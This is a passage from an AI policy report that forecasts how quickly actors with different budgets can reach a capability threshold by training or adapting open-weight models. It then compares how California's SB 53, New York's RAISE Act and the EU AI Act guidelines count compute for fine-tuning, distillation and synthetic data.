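An average wait is misleading when there is a chance that nobody will publish a suitable model. Suppose that chance is 30%, and an actor would wait six months if a model is published and 5.5 years if not. The expected wait is two years, which matches neither outcome. A forecast of a 70% chance of access within six months is more useful.

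A forecaster should also account for the repeated chances that somebody will publish a suitable model. If the chance is only 20% in each half-year, the chance that at least one has appeared is 59% after two years and 91% after 5.5 years. An open model will probably arrive before the price of training from scratch has fallen far enough, even if no particular company is likely to publish one.

### Whether the makers of open models can keep up

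The short waits in this example depend on open models staying close to the frontier, even though their developers have much less compute than the leading companies. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether such companies can make up for a tenfold gap by innovating, copying the leaders' methods or training on answers from the leaders' models. Each approach closes the gap only if it helps the company with less compute more than it helps the leader.

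Leading AI developers probably have an advantage in innovation. Testing whether an idea works in a large model takes a lot of compute, and companies with more compute can also pay researchers more. Many of the most important advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. But a shortage of compute does push developers to find efficient methods, and DeepSeek has produced several.

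Copying helps both leaders and followers, while distillation mainly helps followers. Distillation cuts the compute they need several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it, though Epoch AI does not rule out a breakthrough that changes this.

Some evidence points the other way. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet by Epoch AI's figures, Kimi's training used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and GPT-5's used 6.6 × 10²⁵, over 11 times as much. General progress in training methods over that time would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.3. Copying, distillation or unusually good engineering may explain the rest.

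This comparison is uncertain because the figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and Kimi K2.5's score may overstate its ability if Moonshot trained heavily for public tests. By January, OpenAI had also released GPT-5.2, which scored 154, so Kimi K2.5 had used a tenth of the compute to match an older model rather than the frontier.

Kimi K3 came closer in July. According to Axios, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, and ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader text comparison. Both rankings come from Arena, where people choose which model's answer they prefer. Kimi K3 did not match the leaders on cybersecurity.

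The gap in compute could still widen. US companies are building data centres with millions of chips, and they can use more AI to speed up their research. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that the gap between US and Chinese AI may be growing. But even if the lag of open models doubled from six months to a year, the actor with $1 million would still wait over four years less to reach the threshold by fine-tuning than by training from scratch.

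### Staff, chips, running costs and closed weights

A dollar budget leaves out several obstacles. Skilled people are scarce, and leading AI companies compete to hire them. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. If the actor in the example spends $500,000 on adaptation, the remaining $500,000 pays for fewer than two researchers for a year at $350,000 each. An actor without contacts in the field may not find even that many.

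Access to chips depends on nationality as well as price. The United States already required licences to export advanced chips to China. In May 2026, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clarified that the requirement also covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever they are (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026)). Chinese developers could still rent chips in other countries, which Epoch AI mentioned in April as one of the ways around the controls.

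A new rule restricts such rentals. BIS (2026) says it should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-owned customers.

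In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened US policy by replacing a presumption that BIS would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review. But the November rule makes large training runs harder for Chinese companies that rely on foreign data centres, though it is much less of an obstacle to small adaptations. DeepSeek-V3 needed 2,048 chips for almost two months, while the fine-tuning run in the earlier example took 19 hours on eight chips. A run that small is unlikely to count as significant.

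The rule could still delay adapters everywhere, because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models. If those companies take longer to train their next models, everyone who depends on the models will get them later.

Large open models are also expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At four bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, more than two servers with eight H100s each can hold in memory. Renting three such servers at $2 per chip-hour costs about $35,000 a month. Updating every parameter with the usual training method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the memory alone requires 560 H100s.

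An actor who needs only occasional answers can pay someone else to run the model. In AISI's tests, a simulated attack on a company network that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices may not keep falling, because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). An actor who wants to avoid outside monitoring can't rely on a company that can see the actor's requests.

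People who run models on their own computers wait longer for frontier performance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. The current lag for open models as a whole is shorter because the best of them are larger and need a rack of servers.

Developers can also stop publishing their weights. Meta argued strongly for open models in 2024 but released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a service, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Others have become more open. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1, and Mozilla reports that a major US developer returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, while the US government considered a ban and decided against it. These decisions depend on a few companies and governments, so past lags don't reliably predict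 whether the next model will be open. A switch to closed releases would affect only future capabilities.

### Which route is open to whom

In the worked forecast, actors with different budgets wait very different lengths of time to reach the threshold. The budgets below are illustrative. As before, training from scratch costs $100 million, or $400 million with experiments and staff included. The open model appears after six months, and adapting it then costs $500,000.

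| Actor | Assumed budget | Wait to train from scratch | Wait to adapt an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 | 10.3 years | 4.7 years |
| Academic group | $300,000 | 6.5 years | 1 year |
| Start-up | $20 million | 2.7 years | 6 months |
| Large firm | over $400 million | none | 6 months |
| State | over $400 million | none, if it has the chips | 6 months |

Individuals can afford small adaptations, such as the $3,300 run that used R1's answers to teach a 32-billion-parameter model to reason. For anything larger, they face a 4.7-year wait unless a better-funded group publishes its adapted model first.

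Academic groups often have the expertise to adapt models but lack chips. They can realistically train from scratch only at a modest scale or with public support. Olmo 3, from a non-profit institute, cost $2.75 million in compute, and a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers. An ordinary university laboratory could not afford either project.

Start-ups have the widest choice. A well-funded one can pay for a final training run like DeepSeek-V3's, but experiments add to the cost and the run may fail, so adapting an existing model is the safer first step. Cursor adapted Kimi before it trained a larger model with SpaceX.

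Large firms can usually afford either to train from scratch or to fine-tune, so cost alone doesn't decide which they choose. Thomson Reuters adapted an open model because it needed legal expertise more than a new base model. A firm that wants to reach a capability before anyone else has to train from scratch, because no good enough base model exists yet.

States vary the most in how they can reach a threshold. A rich state with access to chips can train its own model or pay a company to do so, while one under US export controls may have the money for a large run but not the chips. A state can also try to steal a closed model's weights, which would give it a base model without waiting for a public release. Pilz and colleagues list industrial espionage among the ways capabilities spread. For poorer states, an open model is likely to be the only practical route, so their access will depend on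 what foreign developers publish.

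## How laws count the compute of each route

Some laws use training compute to determine which AI models they regulate, because developers can estimate it before training starts and it tends to rise with capability. This works well when one company does all the training, but if a company adapts an existing model, someone else may have used most of the compute.

Suppose a law defines a frontier developer as one whose training compute exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. One company trains an open-weight model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another trains it further with 3 × 10²⁵. If the law counts only the compute each company used, neither passes the threshold, although the finished model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the law assigns the whole total to the last developer to train the model, a student who spends $300 fine-tuning a 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model would count as a frontier developer. Lawmakers and regulators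 have tried a separate threshold for fine-tuning, a running total and a ratio.

### California's separate limit and running total

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model. A smaller adaptation would have counted as a derivative of the original model, and the original developer would have kept some responsibility for it.

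The fine-tuning limit would have covered few adaptations, if any. Cursor's work on Composer 2.5 probably exceeded both thresholds, at an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $52 million, but its base model was far too small to be a covered model. The dollar conditions would also have exempted more models over time. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about $160 million at the prices used earlier, will cost less than $100 million within one to two years if chips keep improving at recent rates, so an equally capable model would then have fallen outside the law.

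Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), sets no minimum training cost in dollars and no separate compute threshold for fine-tuning. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies". If a company pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the model therefore counts as a frontier model.

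All frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report for each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Only these larger companies face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

### Whether an outside adapter inherits the total

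SB 53 is less clear about what a company must do if it adapts someone else's model. The law defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use". *More on SB 53*, a blog post written before the bill became law, concludes that such a company has no duties. On this reading, a company with more than $500 million in revenue can avoid the law by licensing and customising another developer's model.

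A reader of the post disagreed, arguing that the total must include the original training run. The law's text gives this some support, because its definition of a frontier developer refers back to the provision that sets out the total. But it is hard to say that a developer who adapts a model "has used" the compute from another company's training run years earlier. The legislature also wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and counting the original compute would impose reporting duties on anyone who released a lightly fine-tuned copy of a large open model. The blog post's reading is therefore more likely to be right, though only a court can settle the matter.

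If it is right, the 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP model in the example is a frontier model, but no one counts as its frontier developer. The question doesn't affect Composer 2.5, because its estimated total is about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP even with its base model included.

The blog post also warned that a stranger's modifications might oblige the original developer to publish a new transparency report, and asked for a sentence ruling this out. The enacted law has no such sentence, but the reporting duty arises when a frontier developer deploys a model, so the worry is somewhat remote. The original developer may still have to consider what others could do by modifying its model, because under SB 53 deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify, and the developer's risk assessment covers deployment. For an open-weight model above the limit, this arguably calls for something like OpenAI's worst-case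 test of gpt-oss.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. Its recommendations must follow any definition in federal law that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress passes one of the frontier AI bills proposed in late 2026, California could therefore come to treat adaptation as that bill does.

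### New York's short-lived distillation rule

According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also applied to models distilled from these if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million.

At the prices used earlier, $5 million buys about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the amount needed to pass the main limit. The rule could have covered a large commercial model distilled from a frontier one, but it would not have covered anything as cheap as the small models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers.

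Before the law took effect, the legislature removed the distillation rule and the $100 million condition, leaving only the limit of 10²⁶ operations, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it applies from 1 January 2027. As in California, the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

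The law now covers a distilled model only if its own training uses more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's estimated range for the savings from distillation includes a fivefold cut in compute. At that rate, a developer could use 6 × 10²⁵ operations to approach the ability of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶, and the law would not cover the distilled model.

Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That exemption doesn't clearly extend to a company that trains such a model further. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes New York's choice of covered models as conforming to California's, so New York's law is probably also unclear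 about companies that further train another developer's model.

### The European one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models at two levels. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its provider must also test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it against theft.

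The Act does not specify when an adapter becomes a provider, so the Commission proposed a ratio. An outside adapter normally becomes the provider of the modified model if

compute used for the modification ÷ compute used for the original model > 1/3

The Commission chose a ratio because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed limit would cover someone who adapts a large model with a modest dataset but not someone who transforms a small one. The rule applies only to those who modify another provider's model. When a provider trains its own model further, the result is legally still the same model, so DeepSeek did not become a new provider when it turned V3 into R1.

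If whoever adapts the model can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, a fixed limit replaces the ratio. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it is any other general-purpose model.

These fixed values can be far stricter than the one-third ratio. Thomson Reuters' base model, Qwen3.5, would have taken about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens, the illustrative figure used earlier. A third of that is 1.4 × 10²⁴, far above the 2.5 × 10²³ that Thomson Reuters reports for its continued pretraining. If the company had to use the fixed value of 3.3 × 10²², its reported figure would be more than seven times the limit. The standard formula gives 2 × 10²² for the same work, which is below the limit but leaves out reinforcement learning. Companies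 that adapt a model therefore have good reason to estimate its original compute, and the base model's developer can make this much easier by publishing its token count.

An adapter that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only the modification and its training data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified version is presumed to be one too, and the adapter takes on all the duties that come with that status. The European Commission expects the one-third limit to affect an adapter only in exceptional circumstances.

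| Rule | Training from scratch | Outside adaptation | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million, from a covered model | No separate limit |
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Probably only the adapter's own compute | No separate limit |
| RAISE Act, first version | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | No separate limit | Over $5 million, from a covered model |
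| RAISE Act, final version | Over 10²⁶ operations | Probably as in SB 53 | No separate limit |
| EU guidelines | Over 10²³ FLOP, with more duties over 10²⁵ | Over a third of the original compute | Teacher's training excluded |

### Composer under the European rule

Cursor's ratios of about 3 for Composer 2 and 5.7 for Composer 2.5 are 9 and 17 times the European limit, so Cursor would have exceeded that limit even if it had greatly overstated its own contribution.

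Passing the limit alone does not make Cursor a provider under the Act. Cursor must also have modified the model independently, not on behalf of Moonshot, the base model's developer. This seems likely, since Cursor designed and ran the training for its own product. It must also have made the model available in the EU as part of a business. Building it into software sold to European customers would count, wherever Cursor is based.

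The modified model must still be general-purpose. The Commission treats code as a form of text, so Composer meets the normal test. However, a model that performs only a narrow set of tasks well is exempt, and Cursor could argue that Composer is a specialist programming tool. That argument is weaker for Composer than for the Commission's examples, such as models that only transcribe speech or play chess, because Composer plans work, follows instructions and writes explanations in ordinary language.

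The one-third limit is also only an indicator of whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Composer 2's results could support either answer, since it gained a lot on Cursor's own test but very little on SWE-bench Multilingual. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the Act.

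If Cursor is a provider, Composer 2 may also be a systemic-risk model. The Commission's count includes the compute used to produce any existing weights a developer starts from. By the main estimate given earlier, Cursor used 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on Composer 2, which passes the 10²⁵ limit even without the base model's compute. By the lower estimate, Cursor used 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Composer 2 passes the limit only because the 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi, its base model, brings the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵.

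Cursor could still contest the classification, but it would have to prove that Composer doesn't match the most advanced models. The Commission does not accept a developer's safeguards as a reason to exempt a model.

### What counts towards the total

Every compute limit depends on which operations go into the count. In their study for the Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues recommend counting an operation if the answer to either of two questions is yes:

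1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create training material that depends on the model's current state?

The second question concerns the compute a model uses to write answers during reinforcement learning. For example, AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only 10¹¹ to train on it. Counting only parameter updates would have left out more than 99% of this compute.

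Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer could reuse to train another model. They compare such data to text written by people, whose production nobody counts in FLOP. Regulators also can't easily tell how much compute went into the data, since a developer may generate ten answers or a hundred for each one it keeps. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts.

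The Commission's guidelines follow the preamble. Under their annex, a provider checking whether its model passes the 10²⁵ limit must count the operations used to generate synthetic data that is not public. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the operations for all 100 count. Operations used to generate data that anyone can obtain do not count, so a developer can lower its total by publishing its synthetic data. For ordinary general-purpose models, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates.

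| Compute spent on | Expert study | Commission, for the 10²⁵ limit | Cost forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Answers written during reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | Excluded | Counts | Counts |
| Public synthetic data | Excluded | Excluded | Counts if the developer made it |
| Failed runs and exploratory research | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |
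| Training a distillation teacher | Excluded | Excluded | Full cost only |
| Pretraining the base model | Counts | Counts | Full cost only |

Counting the compute used to create private data adds little to the total for a small distillation. Generating the 4.3 billion tokens of R1's fine-tuning examples took roughly 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, not counting rejected answers, while fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student on them took 2 × 10²¹. In dollars, however, creating the data cost three times as much as the fine-tuning. Chips perform fewer FLOP per dollar when generating text than when training, so a FLOP count greatly understates the cost of synthetic data.

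Whether the teacher's compute counts matters more. The student's total is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly all of it from pretraining its own base model. Including the teacher would add at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, almost doubling the total. The Commission therefore counts the compute used to train a base model when an adapter reuses its weights, but not the compute used to train a teacher when a student learns from its answers, even if both contributed to the result.

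The two approaches also differ when a developer combines several models. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute, 10²⁵ FLOP, because combining models doesn't multiply their abilities. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way. The Commission adds the compute of all ten, which gives 10²⁶ FLOP.

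Under some of the Commission's rules, the legal total can differ from the number of operations that chips perform. Recalculating intermediate results to save memory doesn't count, so BloombergGPT's total would be about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, not the 2.4 × 10²³ that Bloomberg reported. Operations count equally at every level of numerical precision, so Cursor's use of 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic may have cut its costs but did not reduce its legal total.

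Providers may estimate compute from the hardware or from the model's design, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A careless hardware estimate can miss that margin, as the 35% gap for Olmo 3 showed. Erben and colleagues would have required providers to use both methods and take the geometric mean of the results, which for Olmo 3 is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

They would also have let developers skip detailed records for techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asked for them. Most of the small adaptations described earlier would fall below that level. The study gives the example of preference tuning for Tülu 405B, an open model, which took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original training. The tuning raised the model's average score from 58.2 to 61.2.

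### Why a regulator can ignore failed runs

A forecaster has to include failed runs such as Bloomberg's because the developer paid for them, but a regulator uses compute to judge what the finished model can do. If two companies produce identical models and one of them first wasted a month on a bad setting, neither model is more dangerous. Counting the failed run could bring only one of them under the law. It would also discourage companies from testing ideas and require them to keep records of every small experiment.

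The Commission excludes experiments that help "only through lessons learnt by humans", although some of these lessons produce recipes that make a final run far more effective. Adding the experiments to the total would measure this effect poorly, because another developer could learn the same recipe from a published paper and train an equally capable model without the original experiments counting towards its total. Benchmark scores are a better way to detect the effect.

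The argument for leaving out failures is weaker if a law also aims to identify rich developers. Erben and colleagues list identifying them as an advantage of compute limits, and the whole research budget is a better indicator of wealth than the final run. California and New York test for wealth separately, using $500 million revenue thresholds.

### Cheap adaptation below the limits

Adaptation that uses little compute can greatly improve a model without coming near any of these limits. An outsider who had turned V3 into R1 would not have become a provider under the one-third rule. The Commission expects a modification above that limit to change a model significantly, but it cites no experiment showing that smaller ones don't. Even the 14.4% that Pistillo and Villalobos propose for a detectable improvement is less than half the Commission's ratio.

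Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose measuring how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. A regulator could compare the original and modified models' abilities across many areas, or compare their answers question by question, which would reveal differences even when the average score is unchanged. Because this takes extensive testing, they also suggest using the amount of compute or data as a proxy, after experiments have shown how well it predicts changes in behaviour.

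Their method still requires choosing a limit. They propose no number and see "no objective and meaningful choice" of the point at which a modified model becomes a new one. They also doubt that developers will soon be able to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model, which makes it difficult to approve modifications in advance.

One of the two main replies from defenders of compute limits is that the original provider remains responsible for the risks of small adaptations. The Commission holds those who make large changes to a model responsible for systemic risk because the original provider can't reasonably foresee what they will do, which implies that it should foresee smaller changes. But this argument works only if the original model is subject to systemic-risk duties. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index but is below the limit by the estimates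 given earlier.

The other reply is that the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of its compute. Erben and colleagues rely on this power in answering Hooker, who argued in 2024 that small models increasingly outperform larger ones. Designation could cover a model like Kimi K2.5 or a dangerous adaptation of it. But the Commission has to notice the model first, and if the model is open-weight, people may have already downloaded it by then.

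The study acknowledges that compute limits would fail altogether if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them with little compute. In 2025, it reported no sign of this. The evidence since then is mixed. Reflection AI and Cursor used more compute for later training than for pretraining, and a running total would include it. But distillation still takes little compute, and the laws in California, New York and the EU all leave out the compute used to train the teacher model.

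None of these limits covers the compute used to run a model either. Erben and colleagues consider that compute a matter for deployers rather than developers. A user can therefore get better results from a smaller model by using more compute for each answer, without changing the model's legal status.

### Limits that age

A fixed limit goes out of date in two ways. As developers spend more, more models exceed it, including some that are no longer exceptional. Erben and colleagues' projections of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. As training methods improve, models with a given capability can fall below the limit.

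The study recommends raising the EU limit to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. The limit would then cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which a regulator can examine properly. Lowering it to follow a particular capability would bring in many older models that pose little risk. Focusing on the most advanced models is a sensible use of limited staff, but once a dangerous capability spreads to models trained with less compute, the limit will no longer cover every model that has it.

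Hooker also criticised the limits of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ as arbitrary. Erben and colleagues agree that regulators should explain their choice more clearly, and propose setting the limit according to how many models a regulator wants to examine. That number depends on the regulator's staff and priorities, so being just below the limit doesn't show that a model is safe.

A limit in dollars would be easier to understand, but it too would need updating as chips improve. The study quotes an estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million, while the prices used earlier give $16 million. Regulators would also have to decide whether to include spending on staff and experiments.

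The Commission can change the 10²⁵ limit but did not adopt the study's proposal in its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines and its published answers to common questions both give 10²⁵, and neither mentions a revision. The Commission did change the lower limit for general-purpose models to 10²³ after a public consultation, because several of the smaller models it had used as examples were non-commercial research projects. It also says it may revise the one-third rule as those who adapt models use more compute.
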